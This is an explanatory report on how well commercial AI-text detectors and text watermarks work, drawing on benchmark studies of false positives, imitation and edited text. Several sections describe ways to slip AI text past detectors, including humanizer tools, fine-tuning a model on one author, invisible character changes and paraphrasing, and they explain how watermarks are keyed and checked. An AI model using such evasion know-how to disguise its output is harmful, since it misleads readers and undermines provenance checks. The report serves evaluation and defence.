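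An experiment with email shows how much the choice of training texts matters. Emi and Spero kept all email out of the training set and then tested the classifier on a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of them as AI-written and missed about 2% of AI-written imitations. After training on the rest of the collection, it made no errors on 1,000 emails that they had held back.

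The current version, Pangram 4, came out in July 2026. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) uses the company's documentation to explain how it works. The program cuts a long document into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and labels every token as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. It then smooths the labels so that they change only at sentence boundaries and each run of one label lasts at least about two sentences. A passage's label can therefore depend on the surrounding text, and the company acknowledges that the same passage sometimes gets a different label on its own than inside a longer document. Las Vergnas, who tried the tool informally, also warns against treating its results as independent of context.

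Pangram 4's overall score is also easy to misread. It equals the probability that the text is AI-generated plus half the probability that it is AI-assisted. A score of 0.5 could mean a 100% probability that the text is AI-assisted, or a 50% probability that it is AI-generated and a 50% probability that it is human-written.

### The Chicago benchmark

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study, is the best-known independent comparison of commercial detectors. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage. Jabarian and Imas then tested three commercial tools (Pangram, GPTZero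 and OriginalityAI) and an older open detector built on the RoBERTa model.

The scores run from 0 to 1. Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 cut its false positives from 0.1% to zero but raised the share of Gemini's texts it missed from 1.4% to 3.8%. For OriginalityAI, the same change cut false positives from 0.27% to 0.11% and raised the share of Claude Opus 4's texts it missed from 30% to 42%. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.71% of human passages at every threshold tested, while RoBERTa wrongly flagged about 90% even at the strictest threshold.

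For their main comparison, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that maximised the share of AI text caught minus the false positive rate. In each row below, the ranges cover both genres, and the ranges for misses also cover all four models.

| Passages | Error | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (novels, résumés; about 800–950 words) | False positives | 0% | 0–0.5% | 0.1–0.3% |
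| | Misses | 0% | 0–3.2% | 0–0.6% |
| Medium (news, blogs; about 200–450 words) | False positives | 0–0.1% | 0.5–1.0% | 0–0.3% |
| | Misses | 0–1.0% | 0–4.5% | 0–2.1% |
| Short (reviews; about 80–130 words) | False positives | 0.5–0.8% | 1.0–2.4% | 1.7–2.2% |
| | Misses | 0–2.0% | 0.5–7.0% | 0–4.5% |

All three tools are far more accurate than ordinary readers, and Pangram does best overall. But the figures somewhat overstate the tools' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas tuned the thresholds separately for each genre, using the same passages they tested on. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels. Someone checking a post about AI risk has no labelled collection of similar posts to use in choosing a threshold.

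The tuning rule also gives a percentage point of false accusations the same weight as a percentage point of misses. Few people who accuse others in public would accept that weighting. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose a "policy cap", in which the user first decides what share of human texts they can tolerate flagging, then sets each tool's threshold to catch as much AI text as possible within that limit. The user can then compare the tools by how much AI text they miss.

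| Cap on false positives | Pangram misses | OriginalityAI misses | GPTZero misses | RoBERTa misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% | over 99% |
| 1% | 0.05–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% | over 99% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% | 97–98% |

GPTZero's miss rate rose from 2.9% to 100% under a 0.5% cap on false positives. Its original false positive rate of 0.71% amounts to about 14 human passages, which apparently scored as high as most AI texts. Any threshold high enough to exclude those passages would also have excluded nearly all the AI texts, so GPTZero could stay under the cap only by flagging nothing.

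GPTZero objects that Jabarian and Imas used the wrong field from its output, one that averages the AI probabilities of individual sentences, and says that users should classify documents with a different field. Their appendix lists the sentence-average field, so the complaint seems fair. GPTZero re-ran the test and reports that its detector wrongly flagged one of the 1,992 human passages and missed 52 of the 7,968 AI passages, while Pangram wrongly flagged one and missed 85.

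This is a vendor's claim. Besides reading a different field, GPTZero's re-run used a version of its detector from December 2025, months after the study came out, and counted "mixed" and "lightly edited by AI" verdicts as detections. The effect of reading the right field therefore can't be separated from the effects of these other changes. Still, the re-run is a good reason not to quote the 100% figure as evidence that GPTZero fails under strict caps.

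The benchmark is also too small to test the error rates that companies now advertise. One passage in 1,992 is 0.05%, so the data could not measure the strictest cap in the study, 0.01%. Even a tool with no false positives on 1,992 passages could have a true rate of up to about 0.15%, by the usual rule that zero errors in *n* trials are compatible with a rate of up to 3/*n*. Pangram advertises a rate of 0.0041% for version 4, or one error per 24,000 documents, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). Kharisma calculates that confirming this would take about 73,000 human texts with no errors.

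*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) provides the closest outside check on Pangram's advertised false-positive rate. It reports results for 20,100 web pages from a control period, when AI text should have been very rare. Pangram 4 flagged two of them, while an open detector flagged 1,593. The advertised rate implies about 0.8 false flags in a sample this size, so two is consistent with that rate, but also with one several times higher.

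### Essays written before ChatGPT

Old texts are useful for measuring false positives because nobody could have written them with a modern chatbot. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied the essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. ChatGPT appeared one day before the 2022 deadline, so the researchers treated all essays from 2020 to 2022 as human-written and counted every AI flag on them as a false positive.

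GPTZero and Pangram can return "AI", "human" or "mixed". The ranges below are for the three years before applicants had ChatGPT.

| Verdicts that count as AI | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one wrongly flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed" with any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram, "AI" | 0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
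| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Counting "mixed" verdicts as detections raised Pangram's false positive rate from at most 0.1% of essays to as much as 2.8%. At that rate, nearly one in eight applicants in 2022 would have had at least one essay wrongly flagged. But in a test by the research group Epoch AI, counting "mixed" verdicts also reduced Pangram's miss rate on AI text that imitated particular authors from 10.1% to 6.1%.

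The two columns also show that the false flags fell on many different applicants rather than repeatedly on a few whose style resembled a model's. If each of five essays had an independent 2.8% chance of a false flag, 13.2% of applicants would have had at least one, which is close to the actual 11.9%. This is less reassuring for prolific authors than the older experiment in which seven detectors made the same mistakes, because almost anyone who writes enough could eventually get a "mixed" verdict.

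A "mixed" verdict is more likely to be false where AI writing is rare. Pangram gave about 11% of the 2025 essays this verdict. If it still gave the verdict to 1.4% to 2.7% of human-written essays, at most a quarter of the 2025 "mixed" verdicts were false. All of the "mixed" verdicts on the 2020 essays were false. A "mixed" verdict on a post from a forum where few people use AI is closer to the 2020 case.

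The admissions essays are better evidence about everyday use than the Chicago passages, since they come from one real institution and the researchers didn't choose thresholds to suit them. GPTZero's re-run of the Chicago benchmark had a false positive rate of 0.05% with "mixed" counted as AI. On the admissions essays, under a similar rule, the rate was 20 to 30 times higher. The two tests used different versions of the tool and different kinds of writing, and admissions essays are polished and formulaic in a way that old novels are not. GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access to its tool, but their results were unfavorable to counting "mixed" as AI. They couldn't measure how often the tool missed AI-written text, because nobody knows which of the later applicants used AI.

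### Non-native writers

The best-known criticism of detectors is that they wrongly flag the work of people writing in a second language. It goes back to a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which every detector wrongly flagged roughly a fifth or more of the 91 essays. The reason may be low perplexity, since learners with a limited vocabulary rely on common words and standard constructions, which a language model can easily predict.

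GPTZero responded quickly, updating its model in October 2023. Emi and Spero report that the new version flagged 7.7% of the same essays, or 1.1% excluding those it labelled only as possible AI. Pangram flagged none of them. It also flagged none of 3,907 essays by American school pupils learning English and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities. Pangram later reported a false positive rate of 0.032% for non-native English and 0.01% for writing in general. The rate for non-native English is about three times higher, but is still only about one essay in 3,000.

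These figures all come from vendors, and the original 91 essays have become a poor test. A detector that makes no errors on 91 essays could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%. The essays have also been public for years, so developers can train on them. Pangram says it kept them out of its training data in 2024, but its own staff write in *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) that public benchmarks "can be trivially trained on" and shouldn't count as a current measure.

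The admissions study is more independent. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants, or for those who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS, two tests of English for non-native speakers. The applicants sought places on a competitive American programme, so their English was probably better than that of many people who post online. Still, together with the vendors' larger tests, the study is good evidence that the 2023 finding no longer applies to the leading commercial tools. It may still apply to older and free detectors, particularly those that rely on perplexity, so anyone accused has reason to ask which tool and version was used.

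Even an unbiased detector may continue to flag non-native writers more often, because many of them use AI more. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Most of those flags were probably correct. If a writer used a model to translate a warning about AI into English, a flag would be correct too, but readers who treated it as a sign of carelessness or deceit would be penalising the writer for needing a translator.

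### Outside the benchmark

A high score on a benchmark shows that a tool can separate the human and AI texts in that collection. Pudasaini and colleagues tested whether such results hold for other collections. They built classifiers from 30 measurable features of a text, such as vocabulary range and sentence structure, and trained them on two public datasets. The best reached an F1 score of 0.97 on the first dataset, but performance dropped substantially on text of a kind, or from a model, that wasn't in the training data. The features that mattered most also differed between the datasets. Many of the human texts in one were fiction, while those in the other came from sources like Wikipedia and Reddit, so the classifiers had partly learned the peculiarities of each collection. These classifiers were much simpler than Pangram's, which is trained on far more varied text, but any detector can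 have the same problem to some degree.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), co-written by Pangram's founders, compares two detectors on real news articles, the closest match to reporting on AI risk. GPTZero checked 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human, and the two tools agreed on 88.2% of them. Nearly all the disagreement was about the articles Pangram had labelled AI, 108 of which GPTZero called human. Nobody knows which tool was right about the articles on which they disagreed.

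New language models are a recurring problem for detectors. RoBERTa was trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and on the Chicago passages it separated human from AI text hardly better than chance. Commercial tools are updated regularly but can fall behind between updates. Kharisma, citing Pangram's documentation, reports that a May 2026 version missed 5.1% of text from Google's Gemini models and that Pangram 4 reduced this to 0.5% two months later. Pangram says that newer models are not generally harder to detect. In 2024 its classifier caught over 99% of texts from seven open models it had not been trained on, though this doesn't guarantee the same result for the next model.

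Short posts are harder to classify because they contain less evidence. If every word added the same independent amount of evidence, the sensitivity index d′ would grow with the square root of the text's length. A detector with a d′ of 6 on a 450-word article would then have a d′ of 2 on a 50-word comment. With the threshold halfway between the average scores for human and AI texts, its error rate would rise from about 0.1% to 16%. Real words aren't independent and real detectors do better than this, but they also make more errors on shorter texts. Pangram (2025) gives a similar reason for refusing to judge texts under 50 words. The word "delve" was nearly 15 times as common in its AI texts as in its human ones, but a single use doesn't show that AI wrote a text, because people use the word too.

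Jabarian and Imas tested passages under 50 words, and Pangram's false positive rate was between 0% and 2.5%, depending on the genre. These results are weak evidence about comments on AI risk, because the figures for news seem to be based on only nine human passages and some of the AI texts were easy to identify. In one published example, the human passage is a crude joke from a 2002 blog, and Claude Sonnet 4's counterpart is a polite refusal to write such jokes. A chatbot's refusal is much easier to recognise than a two-line comment that someone generated to pass as their own.

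In languages other than English, detectors' main weakness is that they miss AI text. According to company figures quoted by Kharisma, Pangram 4 misses 0.34% of AI text in English, 1.8% in French and 5.3% in Urdu, with very few false positives in any language. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports far higher miss rates on its non-English test texts, 29% for Pangram 4 and 64% for an open detector. If a detector doesn't flag a Persian or Urdu post about an AI safety incident, that is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote it.

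Formatting can change a detector's verdict even when the author's words stay the same. Before running their detectors, Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and leftover formatting codes from the applicants' files. This changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. Masrour and colleagues list bullet points, instructions, templated writing and reference sections among the formats that cause more false positives, and recommend plain text over PDFs.

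Writing about AI incidents contains a lot of such material. A report in an incident database usually follows a template, and a technical account may consist largely of numbered steps and log entries. Articles about misbehaving chatbots are also hard to classify because they often quote the chatbot. If a journalist writes 600 words about an AI agent and includes 200 words of the agent's own messages, a perfect detector should label the article "mixed". Someone who shares only that label could then accuse the journalist of using AI to write the article, when the journalist had only quoted the agent.

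## Edited, imitative and disguised text

Most of the detector tests so far used text written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. Detectors make more errors when a model has edited a person's draft or imitated a particular author, and they can fail almost completely when someone has used software to hide a text's origin.

### When a model edits a person's draft

*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) presents a detection method and tests it on 936 human drafts and 936 fully AI-generated texts. It then repeats the test with AI-edited versions of the human drafts, which it still counts as human.

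The results are AUROC values, which measure the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of AI text caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Share of the human draft edited by AI | AUROC | AI texts caught at a 5% false positive rate |
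|---|---|---|
| None | 0.935 | 79% |
| 20–40% | 0.881 | 69% |
| 40–60% | 0.823 | 58% |
| 60–80% | 0.777 | 52% |

The AI texts are the same in every row, and accuracy falls because the edited drafts look more and more like them. Part of the fall comes from the labels, since a draft is still labelled human-written after a model has changed 70% of it, when many people would no longer call it that.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, studied lighter editing. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–15 and 336 from 2023–25. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash polish each abstract and write a new one from the article itself, then ran everything through Pangram and GPTZero.

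| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Originals, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Polished by AI, 2013–15 | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Polished by AI, 2023–25 | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Written by AI from the article | about 97% | about 85% |

Nobody recorded who chose each word of these abstracts, so Karr and colleagues used proxy labels, counting every original as human and every Gemini output as AI. The human label is almost certainly right for the older originals, but the AI label is debatable for the polished abstracts. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the older polished abstracts as AI. Those flags are correct if polished abstracts count as AI text, but false positives if they still count as their authors' work.

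"Light" also understates the editing. The researchers told Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, rather than only correct the grammar, so the figures don't measure how often a detector flags a text after a simple grammar check.

The recent originals are ambiguous too, because some of their authors may have used AI. Neither tool flagged any of the 306 older abstracts, so most of the recent flags probably reflect real AI use. Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts but only 2.1% of those in chemistry, and Karr and colleagues conclude that detectors behave unevenly across fields. But theologians may instead now use AI for their prose more than chemists do, since Pangram flagged no theology abstracts from 2013–15.

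Editing by AI has sometimes made text look more human to detectors. In the 2023 experiment with essays by non-native speakers, the researchers also had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary. According to Schnell, this cut the seven detectors' average false positive rate from 61.3% to 11.6%, probably because the richer vocabulary was less predictable.

Human editing alone can also change a detector's score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) examined academic writing by non-native speakers before and after human editing. One older detector's scores shifted by 0.44 standard deviations on average, and by 0.71 for heavily edited texts. That detector flagged over 99% of the human texts even before editing, so it is unsuitable for judging authorship, but the shift still shows that editing can affect scores.

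Some newer tools try to measure how much AI has edited a text. *MixDetect* (2026) scores every word and separates scope (the share of words affected) from intensity (how much those words changed). Light edits to every sentence and a full rewrite of one paragraph may produce the same overall score, but they would differ in scope and intensity. The tool reached an average F1 score of 0.916 when sorting texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated. Its results are more useful than a yes-or-no verdict to someone who wants to know whether a model only tidied up a warning about AI or wrote most of it.

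Readers also have difficulty with edited text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants correctly identified 43.0% of AI-altered posts and 67.3% of human ones. Excluding "don't know" answers, they judged about half of the altered posts and a quarter of the human posts to be AI, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. Altered posts were hardest to recognise when the researchers had simply asked the model to refine them (38.7%). Telling the model not to sound like AI did not make its posts harder to recognise (44.6%).

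### Imitating an author

Epoch AI ran the clearest test of imitation in June 2026. Its researchers collected 495 human passages that predated ChatGPT, each about 500 words long. The passages came from 99 well-known authors, five from each, and were split equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing.

Three leading models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then wrote two passages for each author. For the first, the model read the author's five passages and wrote a new one in the same style, on a subject it chose. For the second, the researchers turned that subject into a plain request, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and gave it to the same model without any samples. The resulting 297 imitations and 297 plain passages had matching subjects, so the choice of subject could not explain a difference in detection. The researchers also removed titles and headings,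 which might have revealed which passages were AI-written.

| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (3.8%) |
| Plain AI, missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (0.7%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Imitations, missed | 30 of 297 (10.1%) | 32 of 297 (10.8%) | 53 of 297 (17.8%) |
| Blog imitations, missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Fiction imitations, missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
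| Scientific imitations, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reported that the average tool missed about 38 of the 297 imitations, or 13%. The worst results came from particular combinations of model and genre. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations, GPTZero missed 36% of them, and OriginalityAI missed 39% of GPT-5.5's. These three percentages are rough because each is based on only 33 passages.

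The models had to be given real examples before they could write scientific prose that the detectors classified as human. Pangram flagged all 99 of the plainly prompted scientific passages as AI-written, so the conventions of scientific writing can't fully explain the detectors' errors, though they might make anyone's scientific prose hard to attribute.

Essays and newsletters about AI most resemble the blog passages, and Pangram and GPTZero still caught at least 94% of the blog imitations. A technical account of an AI safety incident is closer to scientific writing. If half of 1,000 such accounts were imitations, and a detector missed 25% of them without flagging any human text, 125 imitations and 500 human texts would pass. A text that passed would therefore still have a 20% chance of being AI-written.

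Pangram and GPTZero sometimes returned a "mixed" verdict, which Epoch AI counted as a miss because each passage came from a single source. Pangram gave this verdict to 12 of the imitations and GPTZero to 6. If "mixed" counts as a detection, GPTZero's miss rate on imitations falls from 10.8% to 8.8%, and Pangram's falls to 6.1%. Neither detector called any human passage "mixed", so in this test, counting it as a detection would have caught more AI text without falsely flagging any more human passages.

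That would not hold everywhere. On the admissions essays, Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" verdicts as AI. Suppose this looser rule wrongly flagged an extra 2% of human posts. In a forum with 100 imitations and 900 human posts, it would catch about 4 more imitations and wrongly flag 18 more human posts.

The test covers only one way of imitating an author, with five samples and no human editing afterward. Pangram has also replaced the version that Epoch AI used.

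### Training a model on one author

A model can also learn an author's style through further training. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared this with imitation from samples. Three chatbots first wrote 150 excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, using 20 sample passages and a description of each author's style. Pangram detected 97% of these excerpts and GPTZero 91%, which roughly agrees with Epoch AI's results for fiction, where prompted imitations rarely evaded either tool.

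The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Pangram detected only 3% of the excerpts from these models, and GPTZero detected none. Neither detector flagged any of the human excerpts.

The drop from 97% to 3% is too large to be due to chance, but the sample is small. Each trained model contributed one excerpt, so 3% means one excerpt out of 30. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 17% for Pangram and 10% for GPTZero. A text also counted as detected only if it scored at least 0.9, and a lower threshold might have caught more.

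Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the change to the loss of typical AI habits, such as frequent clichés. They had also hired writers from graduate creative writing programmes to imitate the same authors. Other writers from these programmes compared the excerpts without knowing who had written them, and judged the trained model's closer to the author's style than the human imitation about 74% of the time.

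The training and writing cost a median of $81 per author, so the expense would not stop someone from imitating a prominent writer on AI risk. The experiment used literary excerpts, however, and nobody knows whether the result would be as strong for policy essays.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, created 505,159 AI-written social media posts on 11 controversial topics, some with models they had fine-tuned. Detection worked when the detector's makers knew the model and could use it, as research usually assumes. It became much less reliable when the fine-tuned model stayed private, as it would in an influence campaign.

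### Tools that disguise AI text

Rewriting AI text makes it harder to detect, even when the rewriting isn't meant to deceive. *ARB* (2026) cites work by Mady and colleagues on ChatGPT answers that a model had translated, summarised or paraphrased. Trained detectors that were almost perfect on the original answers were about 12 to 13 percentage points less accurate on the rewritten ones.

The amount of rewriting affects detection, but more rewriting doesn't always make a text harder to detect. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small model lightly rewrote 200 ChatGPT texts from each of two collections, which made them easier to detect, apparently because the small model added its own patterns. After heavier rewriting, the most vulnerable detector caught 67.5% of the texts, down from 99.5%.

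Companies also sell tools, often called humanizers, that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. After Karr and colleagues ran their Gemini-written abstracts through one, Pangram flagged between 1.5% and 3.4% of them and GPTZero about 4%. The same versions of the detectors had flagged 64% to 80% (Pangram) and 38% to 49% (GPTZero) of the undisguised polished abstracts. If any flag counted as misconduct, someone who openly uses AI to polish their writing would be at far greater risk than someone who pays to hide their AI use.

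Detectors can catch more disguised text if they are trained on it. In an earlier test reported in *One pager brief on Pangram Labs*, GPTZero caught 34.5% of disguised text, a standard version of Pangram caught 73.1%, and a version of Pangram trained on such text caught 93.7%. Karr and colleagues tested different texts and versions of the software, so the difference between 94% and 3% does not measure a trend. It does show that a detector's success against one disguising tool is a poor guide to its success against another. Watermarks have a related weakness, since Anthropic says in *SlopShape* (2026) that its own watermark survives light editing but not complete rewording.

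Disguising text can also damage its content. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) checked 363 documents from 11 commercial tools for changes to quotations, numbers and names. Every tool altered such details in a large share of its documents, mostly by rewording quotations. For 10 of the 11 tools, changes to numbers and names alone exceeded the researchers' 20% threshold.

Disguising AI-written text can change its meaning. This is a particular problem for reports of AI safety incidents, which often depend on the exact words in an agent's log or the number of systems affected. Someone might give a model an accurate account, disguise the output and unknowingly publish a false quotation. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the abstracts in their study kept their scientific meaning, so some of the texts that passed may no longer have been accurate.

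### Altering human text as well

Researchers usually test disguised text by altering AI text and comparing it with unaltered human text. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, argue that this is misleading because human writing also goes through grammar correction and formatting. They made the same alterations to human and AI text from two public collections, then ran nine research detectors on the altered texts. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human text.

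Some of the alterations changed the underlying characters but left the page looking identical. Applying one of these to only the AI text raised a weak detector's AUROC from 0.752 to 0.996, because the detector was responding to the alteration. When Shill and Nandi altered the human text in the same way, the AUROC fell to 0.576, and the detector flagged 98% of the altered human texts. In the second collection, it flagged all 1,440 of them.

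One detection method got better at telling unaltered AI and human texts apart when it used a stronger language model to calculate probabilities, but it also wrongly flagged far more of the altered human texts. It flagged 99.9% of them with the stronger model, compared with 2% with a small one.

Cleaning up the characters before running the detectors solved this problem, and the false positive rate that had risen to 98% fell back to 1%. No automatic clean-up can restore words that have been replaced with synonyms. These replacements hardly ever made the detectors that rely on probabilities mistake human text for AI text, but they cut the share of AI text that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%.

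AUROC can be a poor guide to how a detector performs in practice. In this study, paraphrasing the AI texts raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.854 to 0.935 but lowered the share it caught at the fixed threshold from 74% to 68%. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all human authors, whereas someone deciding whether to accuse a writer uses only one, usually a strict one.

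Detectors did poorly on short texts even when the wording was unaltered. At the same threshold, the detector RADAR flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words. Another detector kept its false positive rate at 1% but caught only 32% of AI texts at that length, compared with 72% at full length. None of the nine detectors was a commercial product, so these rates don't apply directly to Pangram or GPTZero, but they are a good reason to be wary of a free tool's result on a pasted comment.

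### A limit on every detector

Better software could fix some of these failures, but Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that there is a limit to how well any software can detect AI text. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. TV is the largest gap, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a model's text falls in the set and the probability that a person's does.

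The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The share of AI text it catches therefore can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. If the detector reached this maximum at every threshold, the area under its curve would be ½ + TV − TV²/2, which gives the bound

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.2, the upper limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so even the best possible detector would rank a random AI text above a random human one at most 68% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, it could catch at most 21% of AI texts. To catch 90% with the same false positive rate, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

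Whether this limit matters in practice depends on how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that TV shrinks as models improve, which would make detection steadily harder. Their evidence came from small networks trained on artificial text and from four sizes of GPT-2. In both cases, the larger models came closer to the text they were imitating. But GPT-2 only continued text, while modern chatbots are also trained as assistants, which may give them habits that distinguish their writing from people's.

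More recent detection results set a minimum for TV, because a detector's catch rate minus its false positive rate can't exceed it. In Epoch AI's study, Pangram caught all the plain AI passages and flagged none of the human ones, so TV must have been close to 1 for that material, even though models had become far more capable in the three years since the bound appeared. TV was at least about 0.9 for the imitations and at least about 0.75 for the scientific ones.

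A small TV seems most plausible for the author-trained models. The theorem applies to any two sources of text, as Sadasivan and colleagues note, including a particular person and a model trained to imitate them. Pangram's 3% detection rate only shows that TV was at least 0.03. A better detector might easily separate those excerpts from human writing, or there might be very little difference to detect.

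### Judging an account instead of a post

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound applies to one observation at a time. Someone investigating a suspected bot on Twitter can collect hundreds of its posts. If TV is *δ* for one post, then for *n* independent posts from the same source

TV for the whole collection ≥ 1 − 2 × exp(−*nδ*²/2)

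With 200 posts and *δ* = 0.2, the exponent is −200 × 0.04 / 2 = −4. Since exp(−4) is about 0.018, TV for the collection is at least 0.963. If human and AI accounts are equally common, the best possible detector is wrong about 40% of the time on a single post, but at most 1.8% of the time on all 200 posts together.

The proof relies on counting a feature across many posts. Suppose 50% of an AI account's posts have the feature, compared with 30% of a human account's. The feature is weak evidence about any single post. But over 200 posts, the AI account should have about 100 with the feature and the human account about 60. Chance variation is only around 7 posts either way, so a rule that flags accounts with more than 80 such posts will rarely be wrong.

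Schnell explains why the two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as human and AI text become more alike. Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence can build up from any remaining difference. If the two sources were truly identical, no number of posts would be enough to tell them apart.

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two models imitate 6,326 real Reddit and Telegram users, based on each user's earlier messages. They trained classifiers on the results and tested them on a collection of Twitter bots that was not in the training data. The best AUROC was 0.72 on single messages and 0.989 when they averaged the scores of all of an account's messages. Averaging 20 messages per account was enough to reach about 0.97.

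Under the bell-curve model used earlier for human readers, twenty fully independent messages would raise an AUROC of 0.72 to over 0.99. The observed 0.97 corresponds to only about ten independent messages, probably because posts by the same account share subjects and habits. Under Chakraborty and colleagues' theory, detection takes more samples when they depend on one another.

The Twitter result is also somewhat optimistic, because the collection predates today's models and contains only bots that had revealed themselves in their own messages. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their classifiers may be less reliable on more advanced bots, and say that nobody should use the classifiers to ban accounts automatically.

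Averaging detector scores over an account's whole history is fairer than searching it for one flagged post, because the average also includes the posts that look human. But averaging only removes random errors. If someone's natural style resembles a model's, the detector will err in the same direction on every post, and a longer history will make the wrong result look more certain. Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human writing, so a detector that separates typical people from typical bots may have had no examples of writing like this person's.

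The method also assumes that one source wrote all of an account's posts. Many people write some posts themselves and use a model for others, and an average over their history can't show whether a model wrote a particular post. An anonymous employee who opens an account to report an AI safety incident may have only one post, and so no history to judge.

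## Watermarks in AI-written text

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a company places in its model's word choices, and a program with the company's secret key can check for it. This could help identify AI text even in a single post by an unknown author, because the check doesn't depend on how the author usually writes. However, few people have access to such a program, and some models leave no watermark.

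### How a secret key leaves a pattern

A language model normally uses a random number to choose among the likely next tokens. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "grey" or "overcast". A watermarking program replaces the random number with one computed from a secret key and the last few words. The result looks random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can later compute the same number and check whether it favoured the word in the text. One match is weak evidence, but a steady excess of matches over hundreds of words is hard to explain as coincidence.

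Anthropic traces this approach to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In his method, often called Gumbel sampling, the program uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate word a number *r* between 0 and 1. It then writes the word with the highest value of

*r*^(1/*p*)

where *p* is the model's probability for that word. Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and gets an *r* of 0.3, while "overcast" has a probability of 0.4 and gets 0.8. The two values are about 0.13 and 0.57, so the program writes "overcast". Over many different contexts it would still choose "grey" 60% of the time, just as the model would without a watermark.

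To check a text, the program recomputes *r* for every word in it. In unmarked text, *r* averages 0.5. In marked text, the average for a word that had probability *p* is 1/(1 + *p*). That is 0.67 for a word with a 50% chance, but 0.5 for a word that was certain, the same as in unmarked text, so a watermark can only work where the model had more than one plausible word to choose from.

The best-known alternative, described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023), changes the probabilities themselves. Before each token, the program sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, using a random number generator seeded by the preceding tokens. It then adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token, which multiplies that token's odds against any red token by e^δ. With δ = 2, green tokens that together had a 50% chance would have 88%. But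 a single red token with a 99.9% chance would still have 99.3%, so the watermark rarely forces a wrong word into a sentence.

The checking program rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up study, gives the test. With *g* green tokens out of *T*, and γ as the share expected by chance,

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*)

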